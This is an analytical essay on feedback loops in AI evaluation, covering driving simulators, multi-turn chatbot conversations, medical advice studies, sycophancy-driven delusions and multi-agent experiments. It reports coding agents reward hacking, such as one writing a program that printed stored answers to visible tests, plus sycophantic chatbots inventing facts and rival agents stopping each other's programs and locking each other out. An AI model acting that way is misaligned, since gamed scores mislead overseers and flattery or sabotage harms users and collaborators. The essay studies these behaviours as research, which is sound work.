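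This is the best evidence that developers can repair a fixed test without fully closing the loop, but it has limits. The 83 planners were variants of five basic designs, all had perfect information about their surroundings, and the closed-loop runs lasted only 8 seconds. Cao and colleagues do not claim that the score predicts driving on real roads.

In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published scores from NAVSIM's first version with those from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator where other traffic reacts. The rank correlation across eight planners was 0.90. Distance from the human driver's path, available for seven planners, had no reliable correlation with Bench2Drive scores.

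The correlation of 0.90 between NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores depends heavily on the weaker planners, so it is not strong evidence that NAVSIM could replace the simulator. Among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, the rank correlation is only 0.6. SafeDrive and SparseDriveV2, for example, scored almost the same on NAVSIM (91.6 and 92.0) but far apart on Bench2Drive (66.8 and 89.2). Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's result to penalties for slow driving, but by their own description, the scoring rules they used report slow driving separately.

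In work at Waymo, closed-loop failures fell predictably as error on recordings fell, but only within one family of designs. A test on recordings may therefore be more useful to a developer comparing versions of one planner than to a buyer comparing rival planners. The link is weaker for general models that answer questions about images. In *DriveHierarchy* (2026), the rank correlation between these models' scores and their closed-loop driving performance ranged from 0.66 for basic skills to 0.42 for higher-level reasoning.

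### A closed loop with outside help

Closed-loop tests can mislead too. In Bench2Drive, a controller turns each plan into steering. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the controller often ignores the plan and steers towards the next point on the route, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. Steering towards the route adds damping that the planner itself may lack.

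When they removed this help on a ten-route subset, the widely cited planner UniAD fell from a score of 53.4 to 19.8 and no longer completed any route successfully. VAD's score stayed at about 52. A dummy planner that ignored its cameras and drove towards the route points at constant speed scored 48.6 with the help. UniAD already ranked last among the eight planners that Wang and colleagues compared, so correcting its score would not change their result, but correcting the other seven scores might.

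### Planners that fail ordinary turns

Three newer simulators, AlpaSim, HUGSIM and Odyssey, reconstruct realistic scenes from real recordings and generate images from wherever the planner has taken the car. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used them to test planners on 269 turns at junctions. The table shows the share of turns passed by the four planners that also had a score from NAVSIM's second version.

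| Planner | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 9% | 33% | 68% |
| DrivoR | 90.1 | 13% | 38% | 54% |
| AutoVLA | 89.2 | 19% | 13% | 42% |
| garage | 88.6 | 54% | 41% | 51% |
| Recorded human drive | 94.5 | 100% | 89% | 88% |

The same four planners passed 86–95% of NAVSIM's recorded turns under a stricter rule. Their ranking on AlpaSim is the exact reverse of their NAVSIM ranking, while their ranking on HUGSIM is roughly the same as on NAVSIM. Part of the difference arises because planners tended to do best on the simulator their developers had worked with. A score from one closed-loop simulator is therefore not a reliable way to rank planners either.

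To find the cause, Gao and colleagues compared the plans garage made from the human driver's positions with those it made from its own. Inside junctions, the plans strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human's path in 2–3% of frames from the human's positions and 12% from its own. Next they rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to turns that a planner had passed. This caused 3 failures in 17 turns for one planner, 5 in 27 for another and 14 in 44 for a third, though for each planner only in one direction. Moving the car 5 cm sideways caused one failure in 176 runs.

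They also reran failed turns, rotating each plan, typically by less than 2 degrees, to cancel the car's heading error. This rescued 36 of 71 turns, while rotating the plans by the same angles in random directions rescued 3. The correction supplied the damping that the planners lacked, so the result comes close to showing that breaking the feedback loop would have prevented about half of these failures. On straight roads, most of the planners corrected their drift on their own.

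This loop runs mainly between the planner and the car's own position. Collisions with other vehicles in which the planner was at fault made up about a tenth of the failures. In the version of AlpaSim that *Lao Siji* (2026) describes, other vehicles follow their recorded paths regardless of what the car does. These results therefore provide little evidence about feedback through other drivers' reactions.

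Training in the loop improved an open-source lane-keeping model that Gao and colleagues studied. The model initially passed 19% of turns in AlpaSim, then 51% after training on recordings and 76% after training with DAgger, which adds situations that result from the model's own driving. They then deliberately pushed the car off course and trained the model to return. It recovered from 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data, but it passed no more ordinary turns. Developers who train for a test with prepared deviations, such as pseudo-simulation, might likewise improve their score without improving the driving.

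### Waymo on the road

Waymo's driverless taxis operate in a real closed loop, among drivers who react to them. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November 2026. Although the analysis is Waymo's own, a system whose errors routinely grew in ordinary traffic could hardly have such a record. The record doesn't show how much simulation contributed, because Waymo has also introduced its service in stages. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that the company had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas.

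On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from freeways, and the company then paused freeway rides nationwide. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The department said the problem had persisted despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps after similar incidents in May. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,800 vehicles in June, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

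News accounts of the order do not describe what Waymo had simulated. Its simulations may have lacked such closures, or included them without reproducing whatever caused the cars' errors on the road.

The accounts give little sign that feedback was involved. The closure was there whatever the cars did, so the failure looks like ordinary distribution shift. Cars with the same software can make the same mistake independently, as these three may have. Feedback would have mattered if one car had followed another in, or if a small early error had grown as a car drove on, but the accounts describe neither. If this was an ordinary shift, Waymo could in principle have caught the problem with a fixed test that included enough recordings of closed lanes.

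## Experiments on conversations between people and models

A driving simulator can calculate a planner's next input, but in a conversation a person supplies it. Researchers have therefore compared models' scores in back-and-forth conversations with their scores when working alone or from a single message. Scores are usually lower in the conversations. But poor communication can lower a score even when no error grows through feedback, so a lower score alone does not establish a failure like Tacoma's.

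### One message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into pieces. One instruction is a maths problem about a boy called Jay, who is making snowballs while some of them melt. In the original, the model gets all the numbers at once. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, and each later message adds one fact. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose the next fact to suit the model's last reply.

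Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Scores were on average 39% lower when the facts arrived one at a time. When the pieces came in a single message, the models kept 95% of their original score, so splitting up the facts had lost little information. In the 2026 conference version, they add that they gave each conversation the score of its best attempt, which should have favoured the longer exchanges.

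The models' reliability fell more than their ability. Across repeated runs of the same instruction, the 90th percentile score fell by 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentile scores more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. Laban and colleagues found that models often guess at missing details early, give a full answer too soon and then rely on it.

Another of their experiments suggests that the drop doesn't come from an error that grows with each trip round the loop. They cut 31 instructions into from two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The drop appeared with two messages, and further messages made little difference. A growing error would have made the eight-message conversations much worse than the two-message ones.

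They also tried repeating the facts. The table shows average scores on four of the six tasks.

| How the information arrived | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One new piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, with all earlier pieces repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One new piece per message, then everything repeated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

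In the last row, the final message contained everything the model needed, yet GPT-4o still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same pieces in one message. Something in the earlier conversation lowered the score. It could have been the model's own wrong guesses, which would be feedback, or the length and clutter of the exchange.

### Deleting the model's own replies

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tried to separate the two. They repeated the test with five models, then replaced each of the model's earlier replies in the finished conversations with the word "Acknowledged". They kept the simulated user's messages and had the model write its final answer again. This removed the model's earlier replies from its input, but those replies could still affect the new answer through the user's messages, which had been written in response to them.

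Deleting the model's replies raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from 55.0 to 57.7, recovering only about a seventh of the average 18.6-point gap between one message and several. Scores rose 22 points on tasks that involved calling software functions but fell 13 points on programming tasks, perhaps because the model could no longer see its own drafts. Among tasks marked right or wrong, 51% of failures became successes and 15% of successes became failures.

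Some answers would have changed even without the deletions, because models don't always give the same answer twice. To check for this, Li and colleagues reran 40 selected conversations with Qwen3-14B, a model with public weights, with and without the deletions. The deletions raised the score by 36 points more than rerunning the model alone did, so in some conversations a model's own words clearly lower the score.

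They then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than with a single message. In 64% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result, but most replacements changed nothing. Replacing an early reply helped only slightly more than replacing a late one. If mistakes had been growing with each exchange, replacing early replies should have helped far more, since early mistakes had more exchanges in which to grow. But the user's messages stayed fixed, so this experiment could not detect growth that depends on the user's reactions.

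These experiments meet the first two of the four conditions for a feedback failure, because the models did well on the fixed test and their output became part of their later input. Some conversations also meet the fourth condition, because cutting the loop prevented the failure. The experiments show little evidence of the third condition, growth.

Newer models seem to lose less. In Li and colleagues' test, the gap was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna and 16.4 for Grok 4.5, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. These figures are not comparable with those from 2025, when GPT-4o lost about 28 points on the same six kinds of task. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team reran their test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the drop shrank from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10–20% on Python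 tasks. Letting a model look up documents does not remove the problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026), which tested questions that require several facts, the best retrieval method had the largest drop.

Evidence from longer conversations is mixed on what happens to an error over time. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight rounds of changes to a program. In 40–73% of tasks, depending on the model, something that had worked earlier stopped working, and later rounds rarely fixed it. This persistence resembles a loop gain of about 1, at which an error neither grows nor shrinks.

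*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) tested models on threads of real patients' questions. GPT-5's score fell from 75 on the first question to 59 on the third, then stayed around 60, while a Llama model's score kept falling through the sixth. The scores may have fallen because later questions are harder. The patients had also written their questions in the original threads, so they were not responding to the model's answers.

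### Members of the public with a medical problem

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the UK for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* and gave them medical scenarios that doctors had written. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each consulted a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Each group produced 600 answers.

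Given the full scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as theirs. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56% of cases, while people using them did so in at most 44%, about the same as the control group.

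The transcripts show where the right answer got lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition alone | Mentioned one in conversation with a user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

In at least another third of cases, a relevant condition came up in the conversation but the user left it out of their final answer. The models mentioned 2.2 conditions on average, of which only a third were relevant, and users were not very good at picking those out. Users also left out symptoms. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user supplied more later.

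A doctor would have asked for more information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new patients at an outpatient clinic. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from only the referral letter and a conversation about the patient's history matched the one they eventually accepted.

The models had passed fixed tests, sometimes scoring above 80% on medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions for which people using them scored below 20%. The conversations also formed a loop, because users responded to what the models told them. But most of the loss came from information that never got across, which could also happen in a single exchange of letters. Giving the model the full scenario prevents much of the failure by supplying missing facts rather than by cutting the loop. In a few conversations, the loop reduced the error because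 the user steered the model away from a mistake.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than real people did. Their scores were weakly related to people's scores for the course of action and unrelated for the conditions, so they were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one, whereas real people's choices varied. A developer who relied on the simulated patients would have overestimated how well people would do and looked for problems in the wrong scenarios.

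The data are from autumn 2024, and newer models may ask users better questions. Users with medical training can also do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, students who used a model gave the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students who didn't.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians became more accurate with a model's help but also adopted some of its errors. When the model was wrong, physicians who had been right switched to its answer about 35% of the time. The rate was 65% when they judged that a cited source supported the model's answer and 8% otherwise. The experiment measures the human half of the feedback loop, but only for a single exchange, so it can't show whether the error would grow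 over several.

### A biased algorithm and the people who learned from it

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, came closest to testing whether an error grows on its way round the loop. Their main experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people looked at groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
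2. The researchers trained a neural network on those answers. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Another fifty people did the task with the network. In each trial they gave their own answer first, then saw the network's and could change theirs. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the share of their first answers that were "more sad" rose from 51% to 61%.

The researchers counted only the first answers, so people must have absorbed the bias instead of just deferring to the network. After one trip from people to network and back, the bias averaged twice its original size over all six blocks and was nearly four times its original size in the last block.

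When people replaced the network in the same chain, no such drift occurred. This was partly because people at the second stage did not amplify the bias, and partly because participants trusted a machine more than a person. Participants changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, compared with 11% of disagreements with a person. Glickman and Sharot separated the two effects by mislabelling the source of the answers.

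| Actual source | Source participants were told | "More sad" in first block | "More sad" in last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | Network | 49.0% | 54.6% |

With people correctly labelled as people, the average was 51.5%, with no significant rise across the blocks.

But the researchers trained the network once and never retrained it on answers from the people it had influenced, so the experiment didn't complete the feedback loop. People's bias rose from block to block but stayed below the network's 65%, so they could just have been gradually learning a fixed bias. To show continued growth, the researchers would have had to train a second network on the last block of answers, show it to new people, and see whether the bias rose again.

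The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct labels with a 3% bias added, its bias was also 3%. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, it answered "more sad" every time. The loop gain therefore depends on how noisy people's answers are, and it could be above 1 for a difficult judgment and at or below 1 for an easy one.

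This network would also have failed a fixed test, because it classified only about two-thirds of the groups correctly and its preference for "more sad" was easy to measure. The experiment is good evidence that people can adopt a model's error and enlarge the original error, but it does not show an error that a fixed test would miss.

In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. A biased algorithm pushed their estimates further upward over time, while an accurate one made them more accurate. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the biased one had influenced them less. This matters for damping because people are unlikely to correct an influence they don't notice.

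### Reports of delusional belief

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, which can encourage sycophancy because people tend to like replies that agree with them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which flattering replies made people less willing to take responsibility or repair a conflict and increased their trust in the model. Greater trust could raise the loop gain by making people respond more strongly to the model's replies.

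The most serious worry is that chatbots feed delusions. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of almost 300 cases in which people became highly confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. One involved Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. He started using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. According to *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), many others had earlier mental health conditions.

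Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, report that two of their team have seen similar patterns in UK mental health clinics. They caution that causes are hard to infer from such reports. The cases describe beliefs that grew over weeks of conversation, but psychosis can worsen without a chatbot, and its early stages might keep someone talking to one all night. A count of cases also has no comparison group, so it cannot show what would have happened without the feedback loop. The chat logs used in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) have the same limitation.

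### Simulated paranoia

Dohnány and colleagues propose that a chatbot and a vulnerable user strengthen each other's beliefs. To test part of this idea, they ran 300 conversations of ten turns between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One played a user with some degree of paranoia who was upset about an event at work. The other played the chatbot, with instructions that ranged from reinforcing paranoia to asking questions. Paranoia in either one's messages increased paranoia in the other's.

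This meets the second condition, at least for two copies of a small model. But influence in both directions does not imply growth, as the example of the cautious homeowner shows. The people in the conversations were also simulated, so the results provide little evidence of how much a real user's belief would change.

### A flattering chatbot on paper

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of the loop. A user wants to know whether a claim is true, for instance that vaccines are safe, and starts out undecided. Each round has four steps:

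1. The user states an opinion. The more confident they are of one answer, the more likely they are to state it.
2. The chatbot draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth.
3. The chatbot replies. An impartial reply gives one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the user just stated, even if the chatbot has to make it up.
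4. The user adjusts their confidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and assumes the reply was impartial.

Each reply multiplies the user's odds on the side it supports by 1.5. An undecided user becomes more than 99% confident in the falsehood once replies supporting it outnumber replies supporting the truth by twelve.

Let s be the share of replies that are sycophantic and p the user's current confidence in the falsehood. The chance that the next reply supports the falsehood is

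sp + 0.4(1 − s)

The first part is feedback, because it depends on what the user already believes. Belief in the falsehood tends to grow when the total is above one half, which is the case when p is above 0.4 + 0.1/s. The table gives this threshold for several values of s. The last column repeats the calculation for a chatbot that can choose which fact to mention but cannot invent one.

| Sycophantic replies | Tipping point if the chatbot can invent facts | Tipping point if every fact is true |
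|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | none |
| 20% | 90% | none |
| 50% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 54% | 80% |
| 100% | 50% | 71% |

Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that leading models are sycophantic in 50–70% of replies. At a 50% rate, a single misleading reply raises an undecided user's confidence to 60%, exactly the threshold beyond which belief tends to keep moving in the same direction.

Researchers simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, hardly any simulated users reached 99% confidence in a false claim. With a completely sycophantic chatbot that could invent facts, half did, and the other half became just as confident in the truth. Even at 10% sycophancy, significantly more users reached 99% confidence in the false claim than with the impartial chatbot, although a false belief tends to fade at that level and users need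 a run of bad luck to become that confident in it.

One simulation removed the feedback loop by using a chatbot that invented things at random, whatever the user had said. Some users still became deluded, but fewer than with the sycophantic chatbot at every level. In a fixed test with equal numbers of users leaning each way, the two chatbots would make false statements equally often, so counting errors would not distinguish them.

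The chatbot that never invents anything resembles the bridge even more closely. It would get a perfect score on any test of whether its statements are true, but it chooses its facts based on the user's opinion, and above the tipping point a false belief tends to grow. In the simulations, restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced the number of deluded users, but not to zero. If it picked its facts without regard to the user's opinion, almost nobody would be deluded. Within the mathematical model, this chatbot therefore meets all four conditions.

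Warning users about sycophancy helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated users who fully understood how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and some still became deluded, even when the chatbot could mention only true facts. Torres also came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his delusion continued.

It is not known whether real people behave like this user. Chandra and colleagues' claim that an ideal reasoner sets an upper limit on how well people could resist seems too strong. Their basic user takes every reply at face value, so a stubborn or inattentive person could be safer. If each reply multiplied the odds by 1.1 instead of 1.5, passing 99% confidence would take a surplus of 49 misleading replies rather than 12.

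The chatbot is also this user's only source of information. A friend or doctor willing to disagree would add damping, which is one reason Dohnány and colleagues worry about socially isolated users.

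## Experiments on agents that use tools and meet other agents

A coding agent that repeatedly runs and revises its own program can go through a feedback loop hundreds of times without human involvement. When several agents share a workspace or a market, each agent's actions also become part of the others' input. Researchers can run these systems many times and change one part at a time, which they can rarely do with people.

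### Code that improves only its score

Developers often have a coding agent improve a program step by step, keeping whichever version scores highest on a quick measure. If the measure is imperfect, the agent may raise the score without making the program better, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked three models to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that each do one operation on a graphics chip. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers cared about how fast a whole AI model trained with the new kernel in place, and they measured this privately. The agents also worked on ten problems such as scheduling and packing, where they saw their scores on only some of the test cases. Each run lasted 100 steps.

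In 73.8% of the kernel runs and 46.8% of the others, the visible score improved but the hidden one did not. For the kernels, the gap between the share of tasks with a visible improvement and the share with a real one grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

Repetition can make an exploit more likely to appear even if the agent never gets any worse. Suppose each edit has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw in the score, and the search always keeps the highest-scoring version, so it keeps an exploit once it finds one. The chance that it has found one is about 10% after 10 steps and 63% after 100, even though the chance per edit stays the same. This is an effect of selection and doesn't require a loop gain above 1. If the agent also sees which trick worked and extends it, exploits become more likely with every round, and the loop itself makes the problem worse. All the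 agents in the study worked step by step, so the results can't distinguish selection from feedback. Comparing them with 100 independent first attempts would help.

*SpecBench* (2026), a larger benchmark by the same team, includes a task to write a compiler for the C programming language. In one run, an agent wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. It also wrote a program that recognised the visible tests and printed stored answers. The search kept this second program, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

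Such outright cheating was rare across the benchmark's 30 tasks. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all the visible tests, which each covered one feature, but only 35% of the hidden tests, which combined features. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, though an agent could produce the same half-finished database in a single attempt. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden scores, and in several settings they widened it.

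The hidden tests that exposed the fake compiler were themselves fixed in advance. The feedback loop ran between the agent and the score it could see, so a fixed test was enough to catch the failure as long as the agent could not see it. Making the visible tests harder worked less well, cutting the database's gap from 35 points to 9 but widening the compiler's by 25.

The team also had agents review their own history for signs of reward hacking. When agents did this after every improvement, the rate of reward hacking fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on the other problems. Reviews after a random 15% of steps helped on kernels, but reviews after 10% or 20% did not, so the benefit at 15% looks more like noise than a reliable remedy.

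Models can start gaming tasks without further training. *Honesty to Subterfuge* reported in 2024 that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini sometimes did so after repeatedly reflecting on their earlier attempts. According to *COBALT* (2026), recent models still adapt their code to faulty test results over several rounds. How far the damage spreads depends on what the agent saves. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a flaw in one conversation may spoil one answer, while a flaw in an instruction shared by many later conversations can spoil them all. But people can inspect and undo a saved instruction.

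Agents don't always game a score more after more rounds of selection. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the software around their own model, and versions were selected by score. On 38 kernel tests not used for selection, later versions gamed the score less often than earlier ones. The researchers could not tell which rewrites caused the decrease.

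### A team in which nobody checks the whole

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked either one agent or a team of nine to write a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could not message one another.

Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

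The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and 1 to 5 points for the two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Neither testing a single agent nor testing a team on the other task would therefore have predicted how a team would do.

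Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. The teams ran the finished program on real data less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they noticed. The table compares each arrangement with the plain team, averaged over the models. The last column shows how much of the advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for testing, noticing and fixing.

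| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught | Left after allowing for the three behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a written safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with both document and lead | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any file. The document seems to have worked by making every coder more cautious. Using the safety lead and the document together was the most reliable remedy on the two tasks, although with Opus 4.6 it left an 8-point gap in the news recommendations. The group chat's gain was not statistically significant. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

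The evidence for the mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Another Claude model judged the transcripts. It had to quote evidence for every judgement, but it also had each run's final result, which may have made the behaviours look more closely tied to the outcome. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

The problem was mostly poor division of work. The coders in the plain team had little contact with one another, and nothing suggests that an error grew as it passed between them. The group chat added a feedback loop and, if anything, helped. The researchers found the problem by running the finished program on 100 prepared patient records, so they didn't need a closed-loop test, but they had to test what the team built rather than rely on what one agent could do.

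### One agent for everyone, or one each

The agents in such a team share a goal. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) instead gave each user a separate agent and made the users compete with one another. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user.

In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Coordinators running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value. Teams of agents achieved 30% when the agents could message one another and 7% when they could not. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. Claude teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator when they had a lead agent instructed to put the most valuable jobs first.

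The second setting was a fully booked clinic, where fitting in an urgent patient meant moving someone else's appointment. Messages seem to have hurt performance here, as Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0% of cases without a message channel and 69.5% with one. This comes close to meeting the fourth condition for a feedback failure, because cutting a loop improved the result. But the agents still shared a calendar and patient notes, so other loops remained, and in the budget setting the same cut made results much worse. Clearer instructions helped more than removing the message channel. When told to book urgent patients the same day and to act on information from any caller, Opus 5 teams improved from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

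When agents shared a food order or a booking and one user had a special request, the request often arrived too late. Someone had sent it to the agent that placed the order in 94–99% of the completed team runs, but it had reached that agent's input in time in only 47–67%. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, the request was honoured in 73% of reruns, compared with 45.5% without the check. Delay can make a feedback loop unstable, but here a late message usually spoiled only one order.

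Agents also overrode one another's edits to these orders at least once in 65–77% of team runs, depending on the model. This could be a growing loop if one override provoked the next, but Paliskara and colleagues did not show that this happened or that overrides caused the poor results. Most of their findings look like failures to divide work or pass on information. Testing one agent would still have been misleading, because in the budget setting a single agent did better than the teams of eight and sixteen.

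A third experiment, in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), shows that groups of agents can make poor decisions when they don't share what they know. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, and each agent had facts that the others lacked. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. With most models, the groups chose correctly in only 17–36% of cases, because agents didn't share their own facts or yielded to an early consensus. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of cases.

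### Copies of the same model

Suppose ten agents each choose between two equally good servers, and each agent picks each server half the time. If they choose independently, all ten will crowd onto one server about once in 500 tries. If they all base the choice on the same number in their instructions, they will do so every time. Testing one agent alone would show a 50% split in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal the difference.

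*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a very similar experiment with groups of nine agents. The agents in a group either all saw the same number or saw different ones. Across all the groups, the set of numbers was the same under both conditions. In two of the models, the agents also chose each service at nearly the same rate. Yet the groups' results differed markedly between the conditions. This kind of failure can occur without a feedback loop when agents share an input and tend to respond to it in the same way.

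Anthropic found that copies of a model share many habits. In one experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. In another, several agents in separate runs called their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although the instructions suggested no subject.

Shared habits make it harder to interpret an observation that Anthropic published in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked without a task, they almost always drifted towards the nature of consciousness, and often from there to gratitude and spiritual language. Each copy's reply was the other's next input, so a slight leaning could have grown with every exchange. That would be a feedback loop with a gain above 1, which a test made of single questions would probably miss. But each copy might also have drifted that way independently, like the writers who chose the same title before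 anyone had commented on their work. Pairing one copy with a scripted partner that stuck to everyday subjects would break the loop and help show which explanation is right.

Growth is easier to see in an experiment where agents shared a queue with limited capacity. Agents that had no other way to coordinate set up programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Crowding probably gave each agent more reason to ask again, which crowded the queue further. But because the agents all chose to send repeated requests, they might have overwhelmed the system even without this feedback.

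The strongest case of escalation involved three agents with incompatible orders. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none knew at first about the other two. They soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction and used increasingly aggressive methods to stop each other's programs and lock each other out. Testing one agent alone would not reveal this behaviour, because it would have no rival.

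The agents could also de-escalate their conflicts. In many runs they worked out that the others were following conflicting orders, apologised in written notes, undid the damage and asked for a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The task and the incompatible orders were the same for every model, so whether the conflict escalated depended on how each model responded to its rivals.

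### Prices that rise without an agreement

Economists were already studying how pricing programs interact. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* showed that simple learning programs could learn to charge more than the competitive price without communicating, but only after long training. When one program cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to high prices.

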